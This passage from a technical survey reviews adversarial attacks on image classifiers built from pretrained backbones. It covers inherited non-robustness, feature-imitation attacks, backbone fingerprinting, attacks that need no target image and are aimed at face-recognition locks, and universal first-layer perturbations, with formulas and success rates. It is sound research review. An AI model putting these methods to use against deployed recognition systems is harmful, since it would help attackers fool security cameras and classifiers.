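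This would explain why a perturbation made on one network often works on others, since networks trained on similar data find similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a dataset of this kind made with a ResNet-50. Attacks made on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned the most from this dataset.

Non-robust features probably don't account for every adversarial image, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features lose much of their usefulness when a network is trained differently, for instance without labels, and that adversarial images transfer poorly between networks trained in different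 ways. These objections matter less for a downstream model than for attacks between separately trained networks, because a developer who copies the weights copies the blind spots along with the features.

In theory, the new model can inherit the vulnerability, but this isn't inevitable. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) analyses a network with one hidden layer and images composed of a few hidden patterns. It proves that some of the weights that are optimal for ordinary pretraining leave the downstream model vulnerable even when its new layer is the best possible. The proof doesn't show how often training finds such weights. In the same setting, adversarial pretraining gives a robust downstream model, provided that each hidden unit learns to respond to a single pattern.

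### Fine-tuned networks against networks trained from scratch

The most direct test of inherited weakness is to train the same architecture with and without pretraining and attack both. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) did this with ResNet-18 on seven datasets in *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*. They trained one network from scratch, gave a second a new last layer on a frozen ImageNet backbone, and fully fine-tuned a third. They then attacked each network using its own weights, with ten steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 0.5, presumably a very small change of half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under attack.

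| Dataset | From scratch | New last layer only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% / 40.2% | 86.5% / 3.4% | 89.8% / 15.7% |
| NICO | 81.3% / 53.5% | 91.0% / 10.3% | 94.3% / 28.3% |
| Flowers | 61.3% / 56.0% | 88.0% / 8.2% | 92.0% / 27.9% |
| Cars | 74.5% / 53.6% | 41.9% / 0.1% | 81.3% / 18.6% |
| Food | 74.5% / 28.2% | 58.6% / 0.7% | 78.9% / 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% / 57.3% | 78.5% / 0.0% | 95.5% / 1.3% |
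| Alphabet | 100.0% / 99.9% | 59.6% / 0.0% | 99.9% / 2.9% |

Under attack, the networks trained from scratch did better than the pretrained ones on every dataset, even where they were much less accurate on clean images. Full fine-tuning was always better than training only a new last layer. The team made the Alphabet set from shifted, noisy letters, with 1,000 training images for each letter. On this set, pretraining did not improve clean accuracy and removed nearly all of the robustness.

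The gap on photographs depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues also tried AutoAttack, a combination of several stronger attacks, with the same budget. Averaged over the six datasets other than Alphabet, accuracy under attack fell from 48% with PGD to 8% with AutoAttack for the scratch networks, and from 19% to 4% for the fine-tuned ones, which cut the scratch networks' lead from 29 points to about 4. On Flowers the order reversed, with 11.35% for the fine-tuned network and 3.48% for the scratch one. PGD seems to have missed many perturbations that would have fooled the scratch networks. This would also explain why the one-step method, FGSM, did slightly more damage to them than ten steps of PGD on four of the six datasets. On Alphabet the gap stayed large even under AutoAttack, with 99.69% accuracy from scratch and 0% after fine-tuning.

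Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to non-robust features transferred from ImageNet. Their best evidence is a universal perturbation computed on the pretrained network. Adding it to images clearly lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but hardly affected those trained from scratch. They also computed a universal perturbation for the fully fine-tuned Alphabet network and tested it on earlier versions from the same training run. It already worked at the very start of fine-tuning, so the weakness probably came from pretraining. This perturbation looks like noise to a person, whereas the one for the network trained from scratch shows the outline of a letter.

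These tests are good evidence that the vulnerability came from the pretrained weights. They don't distinguish non-robust features, which are useful for prediction but easy to disturb, from blind spots that predict nothing, since fine-tuned networks would inherit both. The Alphabet network with only its last layer retrained is more specific evidence for non-robust features. It classified 26 letters with 59.6% accuracy but got none right under attack, so the frozen features that helped it were all easy to disturb.

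Zhang and colleagues also measured how steeply features change as the pixels change. On letters, features changed about eleven times as steeply in an ImageNet network as in a network trained on letters (367.4 against 32.9). Across the seven datasets, fine-tuned networks generally lost more of their accuracy the further a dataset was from ImageNet. This agrees with the larger feature shifts that Nern and colleagues found on unfamiliar images. However, seven datasets are too few to separate the effect of distance from that of other differences, such as image size.

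### An earlier study with the opposite result

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) found in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that fine-tuning made networks more robust. They tested five pairs of datasets, four of digits and one of small photographs, all at 32 × 32 pixels. For one pair, they trained a network on 604,000 house-number digits from street photographs and fine-tuned it on 600 handwritten digits. They then attacked it with FGSM, computed from its own weights, changing each pixel by up to 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its accuracy under attack was 84.96%, compared with 50.86% for a network trained from scratch on the same 600 digits.

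The same study found the reverse when the attacker had only the source network. The team trained a network on one set of handwritten digits, MNIST, and fine-tuned it on another, USPS. They also trained a network from scratch on USPS. Perturbations computed on the MNIST network reduced the fine-tuned network's accuracy to 17.53%, while the network trained from scratch stayed above 80%.

In this experiment, perturbations computed on the source network did more damage to the fine-tuned network than FGSM perturbations computed on the fine-tuned network itself. An attacker with full access could also submit the image made on the source network, so the fine-tuned network's accuracy against such an attacker is at most 17.53%. FGSM, a one-step attack, therefore overstated the network's robustness. This explains only part of the conflict with the 2023 results, because Zhang, Sang and colleagues also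 ran FGSM, at two budgets, and their fine-tuned networks did worse than the ones trained from scratch in 13 of 14 comparisons.

The baselines also differed. The scratch networks in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* learned from very few images, only 74 for USPS. A scratch network trained on 50 handwritten digits scored 71.45% under attack, 14 points below the fine-tuned one. Adding more digits improved the scratch network, while the fine-tuned one stayed about the same. Some of the benefit of pretraining therefore came from more data. But weak baselines can't be the whole explanation, since the 2023 scratch networks for pets and flowers were only about 61% accurate on clean images and still did better than the fine-tuned ones under PGD.

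A more important difference may be how closely the two tasks were related. A network trained on 604,000 house-number digits has already learned to tell the ten digits apart, so fine-tuning only adapts it to handwriting. An ImageNet network fine-tuned to recognize car models or letters has to reuse features learned for a different task. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* tested this on a small scale. With equal amounts of data, starting from the more similar of two digit sets made the fine-tuned network more robust to direct attack but more vulnerable to perturbations from the source network. Neither team varied the attack, the amount of data and the similarity of the tasks one at a time, so the results don't show exactly how much each contributed.

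### Attacks made on the pretrained network

The two studies disagree about direct attacks, but both found that perturbations made on the source network work much better on fine-tuned networks than on networks trained from scratch. This finding matters more when the attacker cannot see the finished model. In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) tested it on five photographic datasets. They computed each perturbation using only a public ResNet-18, by driving one of its final features to an extreme value, and then tested the perturbed images on downstream models. The figures are attack success rates, counting only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

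| Training method | Dogs | Birds | Actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer only | 96.1% | 96.5% | 92.5% | 89.0% | 86.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.4% | 50.3% | 73.8% | 54.8% | 14.1% |
| From scratch | 6.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 3.0% |

The budget was 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, large enough to be easily visible, so we can infer little about subtle attacks from these rates. But all three kinds of model faced the same perturbations, and those trained from scratch withstood nearly all of them. They were also less accurate on clean images, which is the main drawback of using random starting weights as a defence. Chin and colleagues found that the attack worked less often the further a model's weights had moved from the pretrained ones. We would expect this from the four-pixel example, although much of the contrast comes from the scratch models, which never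 shared those weights.

An attacker may not need the original pretrained network. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of models on eye photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph nodes, and used one model in each pair to attack the other. The attacks could transfer far better when both models started from ImageNet weights than when both started from random weights, even between different architectures. The effect was larger where pretraining had improved accuracy more.

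*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) had better-matched baselines. Its networks for retinal scans and chest X-rays were roughly 95% and 98% accurate, with or without pretraining. Universal perturbations computed from everyday photographs instead of medical images were less effective on networks trained from random weights than on fine-tuned ones, but still had some effect. However, the attacker had the finished model's weights, so the experiment is evidence that fine-tuned models still react to ordinary photographs in exploitable ways, but it did not test perturbations made on the pretrained network.

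The kind of perturbation also affects how much weakness survives fine-tuning. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), compares eight ResNet-50 backbones, seven of them pretrained without labels. They ranked the backbones by how much accuracy each lost under attack on ImageNet, and again after adapting them to other classification tasks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

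| Attack | New last layer only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A separate perturbation for each image | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| One universal perturbation | 0.83 | 0.88 |

After full fine-tuning, a backbone's vulnerability on ImageNet to perturbations computed separately for each image barely predicted its vulnerability on the new task (correlation 0.12), but its vulnerability to universal perturbations remained a good predictor (0.88). Çağatan and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations exploit weaknesses spread across the whole feature space, which fine-tuning does little to remove. With only eight backbones, the exact correlations are uncertain, but the difference between them is large.

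## Imitating another image's features at the last frozen layer

An attacker can use the frozen layers to make a model give a particular wrong answer. Images with the same features at the last frozen layer get the same output, so the attacker picks a photograph from the desired class and alters another photograph until its features resemble those of the first. Wang and colleagues tested this attack on four classifiers in 2018. It produced the chosen label more than 90% of the time when the developer had trained only a new last layer, and about 1% of the time when the developer had retrained every layer.

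### The optimisation problem

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, a study of ordinary ImageNet networks. They took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered the first of each pair so that its features in the next-to-last layer came close to those of the second, changing each colour value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network never gave an altered image its original label, and in 95% of cases it gave the label of the second photograph.

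Wang and colleagues applied the idea to downstream models whose new layers the attacker cannot see. Let $T_K(x)$ be the values that the pretrained model produces at layer $K$ for image $x$. The attacker starts from a source image $x_s$ and a target image $x_t$, and looks for an altered source $x_s'$ that solves

$$\min_{x_s'} \|T_K(x_s') - T_K(x_t)\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x_s', x_s) < P$$

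The first expression is the straight-line distance between the two sets of features, $d$ measures visible distortion, and $P$ is the perturbation budget. The attacker needs the pretrained model, one image of the target class and a choice of $K$, but not the downstream model or its training data.

For $d$ the team used DSSIM, or structural dissimilarity, which follows human judgement of image quality more closely than a limit on each pixel does. It comes from a similarity score, SSIM, that multiplies three comparisons:

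$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

$$\mathrm{DSSIM}=\frac{1-\mathrm{SSIM}}{2}$$

The first factor compares average brightness ($\mu$) and the second compares contrast ($\sigma$, the standard deviation of the pixel values). The third compares structure, using the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which is large when the pixels of the two images rise and fall together. The $C$ terms are small constants. DSSIM is 0 for identical images and approaches 1 when one image is the negative of the other. If two images have the same brightness and contrast, a DSSIM of 0.003 corresponds to a pixel correlation of about 0.994. The experiments used a version that repeats the comparison at several resolutions.

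The team also tried limiting the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values instead of DSSIM, with a budget that gave a similar success rate. The resulting faces had noticeable tattoo-like patterns, whereas the DSSIM images looked unchanged. The researchers judged the images by eye, without a panel of viewers.

The attack used 2,000 steps of gradient descent to minimize the feature distance plus a penalty that grows when the distortion exceeds $P$. Each pair of images took about two minutes on one graphics card.

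Feature imitation is less suited to untargeted attacks because it needs a target image. For the untargeted case, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker five target images from different classes, kept the closest imitation, and counted any wrong label as a success. Arakelyan and colleagues later avoided the need for target images by pushing the features away from those of the clean image. On models built from 21 backbone families, their method beat a strong query-based attack and came close to white-box results.

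### Success on four tasks

Wang and colleagues attacked the most accurate version of each of their four downstream models. The face model came from VGG-Face, a network trained on 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 people, none of them among the 65 people in the new task. Each success rate for targeted attacks is based on 1,000 random pairs of source and target images.

| Task | Pretrained model | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
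|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG16 (ImageNet) | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 (ImageNet) | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | None | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The perturbation budget was 0.003 for faces and flowers and 0.005 for irises. For traffic signs, the paper gives 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another. The image pairs were random, so many were difficult. In one, a male actor's picture had to be classified as an actress.

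Success fell as the developers retrained more layers. The targeted success rate for flowers was about what random guessing among 102 classes would give, so the imitation had essentially stopped working, although the perturbation still caused some errors. The traffic-sign model misclassified nearly all the altered images but assigned fewer than half to the intended class. The four tasks also differ in architecture, budget and number of classes, so the table alone can't show how much of the decline came from retraining.

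### Choosing the layer

In those tests, the attacker knew which layers the developer had frozen. The team then repeated the attack at every layer of the pretrained model, as an attacker who didn't know this might have to.

For faces, the attack worked best when it imitated the last frozen layer, layer 15. Targeted success stayed above 88% from layer 13 upwards but dropped to 1.2% at layer 10 and below. For irises, it fell from about 96% to under 40% over the same range. For traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, again the last frozen layer, and declined on both sides. The developer had retrained the weights above layer 10, so the attacker was imitating features that the downstream model no longer computed. The flower model had no frozen layers, and attacks on it had low success rates at every layer.

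Untargeted attacks on irises succeeded nearly every time, whichever layer the attacker chose. The 100% untargeted success rate is poor evidence that imitation worked, because the iris model was unusually sensitive to noise. Randomly deleting 2% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 88% to 52%.

These curves suggest a way to find the last frozen layer. The attacker starts with the deepest layer that the developer might have frozen, submits a few altered images, and repeats this for earlier layers, one at a time. The success rate rises as the attacker approaches the last frozen layer and falls after passing it.

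### Why early features are hard to imitate

An exact match at layer 10 of the face model would also be an exact match at layer 15, because the layers in between are frozen. The attack fails at layer 10 because the attacker can't get close enough to a match. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that early features represent lines and edges, and a barely visible change can't replace one photograph's lines and edges with another's.

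Sabour and colleagues measured how hard this imitation is on CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet network. They divided the feature distance between the two photographs after the attack by the distance before it. A ratio of 0 means perfect imitation, and 1 means no progress.

| Largest change per colour value | Second convolutional layer | Next-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 255 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
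| 10 of 255 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 25 of 255 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Even with 25 steps per colour value, the imitation of the early layer was worse than the imitation of the late layer with 5.

An experiment in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* gives a more visual explanation. The researchers built images from scratch to match the features of a photograph of a plane, with no limit on how the images could look. Images that matched early features showed a recognisable plane, while those that matched late features looked like abstract noise. The distortion budget prevents an attacker from adding visible details of the plane, but matching late features leaves far more freedom.

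The number of values to match matters too. CaffeNet's second convolutional layer has 186,624 values and its input has 154,587, so the attacker has more values to match than input values to adjust. The next-to-last layer has only 4,096. Size isn't the whole explanation, because Sabour and colleagues got closer to the target at the third convolutional layer, with 64,896 values, than at an earlier one with 43,264.

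Depth also helps the attacker, because each layer can build on changes in the one before. To test this, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation, which assumes that features change everywhere at the rate they change near the source image. Imitations made with the approximation never closed more than about a fifth of the distance to the other image's features. Those made with the real network closed half or more, even at the second convolutional layer if the budget was large enough.

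Training on photographs may not be necessary for this weakness. When Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random orthonormal weights, the ratio at the next-to-last layer was again 0.12 with a budget of 10 steps. A network trained from scratch could therefore be just as vulnerable to an attacker who had its weights. Pretraining exposes a model to outside attackers because the weights it reuses are public.

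A detector that shares only its stem and first residual stage with a public network is hard to attack this way, because the attacker would have to match the other image's features at early layers, where matching is hardest.

### Attacking through the pretrained model's own labels

Wang and colleagues tested a simpler approach, fooling the pretrained classifier with a standard attack and checking whether the same images fooled the downstream models. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong white-box method that looks for the smallest change that alters a network's label. On each of the four tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the images fooled the downstream model.

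They attribute the failure to the new last layer, which divides the features into classes differently. Suppose the old layer separates two dog breeds at a feature value of 0.5, and an image has a value of 0.48. The attack only has to raise the value to 0.51 to change the predicted breed. If the new layer separates roses from tulips at 0.9, or uses another feature, the same change leaves the predicted class as it was.

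The old labels can still be useful if the attack doesn't stop at the first boundary. Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, designed an attack for someone who knows the backbone but not the downstream classes, or even how many there are. The attack has three steps:

1. Run the clean image through the original ImageNet classifier and rank the 1,000 classes by score.
2. Choose a class near the top of the ranking, other than the first.
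3. Use PGD to push the image towards that class, within a budget of 8/255.

The attacker uses the ImageNet classes only to find a direction in which the features move easily, so the classes need not include the object in the picture. Classes near the top of the ranking worked better than unlikely ones, which suggests that directions that most easily confuse the old classifier also tend to confuse the new one.

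The downstream model was an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a new last layer for classifying enlarged CIFAR-10 images, though the paper also calls the attacked backbone a ResNet-18. Eighty steps of PGD raised the error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, so the model was fragile even without an attack. Among images the model had originally classified correctly, the attack caused errors on about 57% and the noise on about 29%.

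The gap between this result and the 0.3% is probably due largely to the size of the perturbation. The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps the perturbation as small as possible, while PGD continues to use its perturbation budget after the predicted label has changed. The fragility of the CIFAR-10 model may also explain part of the gap.

Abdelkader and colleagues also tested how much an attacker loses by ignoring the classification layer. The attacker knew the classes and had a network trained separately on the same data. The attack used the distance from the image's features to the average features of each class instead of class scores. With a budget of 8/255, it reduced another CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 10.57%, compared with 11.01% for ordinary PGD using the classification layer.

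### Identifying the pretrained model

All these attacks require the right backbone. Wang and colleagues found a way to identify it when the developer has trained only a new last layer. Such a model computes its class scores as

$$S(x) = W_N\, T_{N-1}(x) + B_N$$

where $W_N$ holds the weights of the new layer and $B_N$ is a fixed list of numbers, one per class, called the biases. For each public model that the developer might have used, the attacker makes an image whose features $T_{N-1}(x)$ are all close to zero, by the same optimisation as before but with zeros as the target. If the guess is right, the first term disappears and only the biases remain. These are nearly equal, so the model gives every class about the same probability. If the guess is wrong, the features aren't zero and the probabilities are uneven as usual.

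The team measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure wealth inequality. It is 0 when all classes have the same probability and close to 1 when one of many classes has nearly all of it. With only three classes the maximum is 0.67, and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a coefficient of 0.65.

The researchers built seven downstream models, each from a different public network, and tested all seven networks as candidates for each model, using ten images per candidate. The average coefficient was at most 0.058 when the candidate was correct and at least 0.443 when it was not, so a cut-off of 0.1 separates the two. The method could even distinguish two releases of InceptionV3 with the same architecture but different weights. It failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, where developers had retrained more layers and the coefficient stayed above 0.839.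 An attacker can still learn from this failure, which suggests either that the backbone is unknown or that imitation will work less well on the model.

The method needs the model's probabilities, which many services hide. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* describes one that needs only the top label. For each candidate backbone, the attacker takes an ordinary photograph and builds a second image with nearly the same late features in that backbone. If the downstream model uses that backbone, it should usually give both images the same label. The researchers made 100 such pairs for each of seven candidates, but 50 pairs were enough to identify the backbones of all 126 models they tested.

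When developers discarded the last two blocks of the backbone, the method's accuracy fell to 65.87%. The early features of different networks are too similar to reveal which network a model came from. The method also wrongly named a candidate for 5 of 18 models built on a network outside the candidate list and for 5 of 36 models trained from scratch.

Wang and colleagues then combined identification and attack on models that they built by following the tutorials of three popular tools.

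| Tool | Pretrained model | Layers trained | Budget | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud ML | InceptionV3 | New last layer | 0.001 | 96.5% |
| Microsoft CNTK | VGG16 | New last layer | 0.003 | 99.4% |
| PyTorch | ResNet-18 | New last layer | 0.001 | 88.0% |
| PyTorch | ResNet-18 | All | 0.001 | 87.4% |

The attack's success in the last row is surprising after its failure on flowers. The team attributes this to the tutorial training for only 25 passes through the data at a low learning rate, which barely moves the weights. The number of classes is probably another reason, since the PyTorch model only tells ants from bees, so any error is also the targeted one. Its 87.4% is therefore more comparable to the 37.25% untargeted rate for flowers than to the 1.1% targeted rate. The difference is still large, so it isn't safe to assume that fine-tuning every layer stops the attack.

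### Attacking without a picture of the target

Someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock may have no photograph of anyone it accepts. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) presents an attack for this case, which makes one of the backbone's final features very large and keeps the rest at or near zero.

The attack exploits softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the new last layer gives feature $i$ a weight of 0.02 for Alice and 0.01 for Bob. If the feature has a value of 24 and all others are zero, the scores are 0.48 and 0.24, and Alice's probability is 56%. At a value of 1,000, the scores are 20 and 10, and her probability exceeds 99.99%. The attacker doesn't know the weights, but one class nearly always has a larger weight for the feature than the others do.

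To make such an image, the attacker minimises

$$L = \gamma\,(F_i(x) - 1000)^2 + \beta \sum_{l\neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(F_l(x))^2$$

where $F_l(x)$ is the $l$-th feature of the image. The first term raises the chosen feature towards 1,000. The second lowers any other feature that is above zero and ignores those already below it, since the network's own ReLU will set them to zero anyway. Rezaei and Liu used $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$. VGG-Face has 4,096 final features, so an attacker can prepare up to 4,096 images once and try them on any model built from it.

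On models that recognised five people, an average of 87.8% of the prepared images were classified as one of them with at least 99% confidence, compared with 12.6% of random photographs of other faces. ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, reached 76.1% but needed about a million queries, while each prepared image needed one. On models that recognised 20 people, the prepared images' success rate fell to 79.2%. Reaching a specific person could take many more images, since the attacker needed 413 to produce a match for each of the 20 people at least once, and 2,836 when some people had far fewer training photographs than others.

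Retraining more layers made the attack less effective but did not stop it. Chin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used a version of this attack on fine-tuned models.

Rezaei and Liu set no limit on distortion, and the starting image can be blank or random. This suits an attacker facing an unattended camera system, but not one who needs the image to look normal to a person. The extreme feature value of 1,000 is also easy to detect, because the largest feature in ordinary face images averaged about 24 and never exceeded 47.22. When Rezaei and Liu aimed for 50 instead, the success rate fell to 0.0007%.

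### Training a generator to imitate one image

Wang and colleagues' attack solves a new optimisation problem for every image. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, train a second network, a generator, to produce the perturbations. The attacker picks one target image $x_t$ and trains the generator $G$ on any available collection of pictures to minimise

$$2\,\|E(x + G(x)) - E(x_t)\|_2 + \|G(x)\|_2$$

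where $E$ is the public backbone. The first term draws the features towards those of the target, and the second keeps the perturbation small. After training, the generator needs a single pass to make a perturbation for a new image. It always steers towards the same target, so a different target requires more training.

Lei and colleagues call this the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders (backbones). But Wang and colleagues' attack was already targeted and needed no access to the downstream model, so the new part is the generator.

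The experiments used ten ResNet-18 backbones, each pretrained on CIFAR-10 by a different method, nearly all self-supervised. The backbones stayed frozen, and the downstream tasks were CIFAR-10 itself, STL10 (photographs of mostly the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10) and Animals-10. The table gives the share of all altered images that the downstream model assigned to the target image's class, averaged over the ten backbones.

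| Images used to train the generator | CIFAR-10 task | STL10 task | Animals-10 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Animals-10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

Each task has ten classes, so roughly 10% of the images belong to the target class without any attack, and most of the rates are far above that. The lowest average is 60.8%, with individual backbones ranging from 21.2% to 98.3%. In that test, the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10 images, so the choice of training images matters when the downstream task is unfamiliar.

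The attack depended on tailoring the perturbation to each image, because one pattern can't easily move many different photographs to the same point in feature space. When Lei and colleagues replaced the generator with one fixed perturbation for all images, the average success rate over seven backbones fell from nearly 100% to 35% on CIFAR-10, 76% on STL10 and 9% on Animals-10.

The attack still worked after fine-tuning. On six backbones that Lei and colleagues fine-tuned for STL10, average success was 84.3% for one and above 99% for the others. They suggest this is because fine-tuning hardly changed the backbone's weights, which is similar to how Wang and colleagues explained their PyTorch result. In some cases, success fell more when the generator had been trained on a different backbone from the one it attacked. A generator trained on SwAV reached the target 93.3% of the time on SimCLR,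 but only 3.6% of the time on VibCreg.

These backbones were trained on small CIFAR-10 pictures, and none of the tasks had more than ten classes, so the rates may not carry over to ImageNet backbones that must make finer distinctions. The closest check used CLIP, a much larger model trained on images and their captions. The rates for CLIP ranged from 67.7% to 100%, depending on the task and the pictures used to train the generator.

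## A universal perturbation aimed at the first layer

Early features are hard to imitate, but an attacker who will accept any wrong answer can disturb them instead. In 2022, Ban and Dong did this with a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image. They computed it from the first layer of a pretrained model, without any information about the downstream task. They fully fine-tuned three such models on ten tasks each. The fine-tuned models misclassified 72% to 95% of perturbed images on average, depending on the backbone, compared with about 13% of clean ones.

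### How far each layer moves during fine-tuning

Ban and Dong chose the first layer because fine-tuning changes it least. They compared the weights of three networks before and after fine-tuning, measuring the change in each layer by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. In all three networks, the norm was smallest near the input and grew towards the output.

All three networks had learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. Two were a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 trained with SimCLRv2, a contrastive method that trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph and different features to different photographs. The third was ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer trained as a masked autoencoder.

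The norm adds up over all the weights in a layer, so it depends on the layer's size. If one layer has 100 times as many weights as another and every weight moves by the same amount, the norm of its change is ten times as large. A ResNet's late layers have far more weights than its early ones, so size alone could produce part of the trend. Rescaling the norms to run from 0 to 1, as Ban and Dong did for their graphs, doesn't correct for this. The transformer is better evidence because its blocks are all the same size.

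### Making the first layer respond as strongly as possible

The attack looks for the pattern $\delta$ that makes the first layer's activations as large as possible, averaged over ImageNet photographs $x$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.05}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\|f^1(x+\delta)\|_F^2\right]$$

$f^1(x+\delta)$ stands for the first layer's activations on the perturbed photograph, and the squared norm is the sum of their squares. The formula uses no labels or class scores. The attacker finds the pattern with a loop like PGD's, but uses a new batch of 16 photographs in each round and adjusts one pattern for all of them. Ban and Dong ran this loop for up to 60,000 rounds. The "first layer" is the stem in the ResNets and the whole first block, including its attention step, in the transformer.

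A single pattern can work on many photographs because the first layer is linear up to its ReLU. If $W$ holds the filter weights, $x$ is a photograph and $\delta$ is the pattern, then $W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta$, so the pattern shifts each filter's response by the same amount in every photograph. The four-pixel perturbation described earlier raises its filter's response by 0.2 whatever the four pixels show. ReLU makes the shift in deeper layers depend on the photograph, so it is harder to find one pattern that works on all of them.

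Squaring the activations gives more weight to filters that photographs already activate strongly. Raising a response from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.09 to the sum, while raising one from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. The pattern therefore tends to amplify the filters that the network uses most. Ban and Dong's feature maps from a car classifier suggest how this causes errors. On a clean photograph, the fine-tuned network responded mainly to distinctive details such as tyres and lamps. Adding the pattern raised activations across the whole map, so these details no longer stood out.

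They also tried two variants. The first raises the activations of the first two layers together, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the second layer counts. The other adds artificial images to the ImageNet photographs, because downstream images may differ from ImageNet's in average brightness and contrast. Its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\|f^1(x+\delta)\|_F^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\left[\|f^1(n+\delta)\|_F^2\right]$$

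where each $n$ is an image of pure Gaussian noise. On the scale from 0 to 1, its mean is a random number between 0.4 and 0.6 and its standard deviation a random number between 0.05 and 0.1.

The ResNets' gain came from varying the noise's mean and spread. On ResNet-50, the average success rate was 71.16% without noise, 69.50% with noise fixed at ImageNet's mean and spread, and 77.80% with varied noise. For the transformer, both kinds of noise gave 95.30%, slightly above the 94.00% without any. On ResNet-101, using ImageNet photographs alongside the noise improved the success rate by only 1.52% over noise alone, so an attacker may hardly need ImageNet.

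### Earlier universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one faint pattern can change a network's answer on most photographs. They looked for a pattern $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_\infty \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1-\tau$$

where $k(x)$ is the predicted label, $\xi$ the perturbation budget and $\tau$ the share of images on which the pattern may fail. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of photographs. Whenever the pattern fails to change a photograph's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would do so, adds it to the pattern and cuts the result back to the budget.

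The patterns came from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and changed each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. On 50,000 new photographs, they changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the predicted labels, depending on the network. This fooling rate counts every changed label, whether or not the original was correct. The patterns also worked on other architectures. One made on VGG-19 changed at least 53.6% of the labels on each of five other networks.

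Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced this to a regularity in how networks separate classes. For each photograph, they computed the smallest change that alters its label, and found that a small set of directions could account for most of these changes. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed nearly 38% of CaffeNet's labels, compared with about 10% for a random pattern of the same size.

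This method depends on the network's class boundaries, which a downstream developer replaces, and on having suitable photographs. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, avoided both by attacking the activations. They fed the network the pattern alone, with no photograph underneath, and adjusted it to minimise

$$-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\bar{l}_i(\delta)$$

where $\bar{l}_i(\delta)$ is the average activation at layer $i$ and $K$ is the number of layers attacked, usually all the convolutional ones. Multiplying the averages keeps one layer from dominating. If two layers average 0.1 and 10, doubling the first adds only 0.1 to their sum, but it doubles their product just as doubling the second would.

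Fast Feature Fool took one or two minutes per network, compared with roughly one to four hours for the 2016 method. It was less effective on ImageNet, with fooling rates from 43.62% to 81.59% at the same perturbation budget, but its patterns depended less on the training data. When Mopuri and Garg tried them on networks of the same design trained to recognise scenes, the fooling rates changed by 4 to 19 percentage points, compared with 19 to 30 for the older method.

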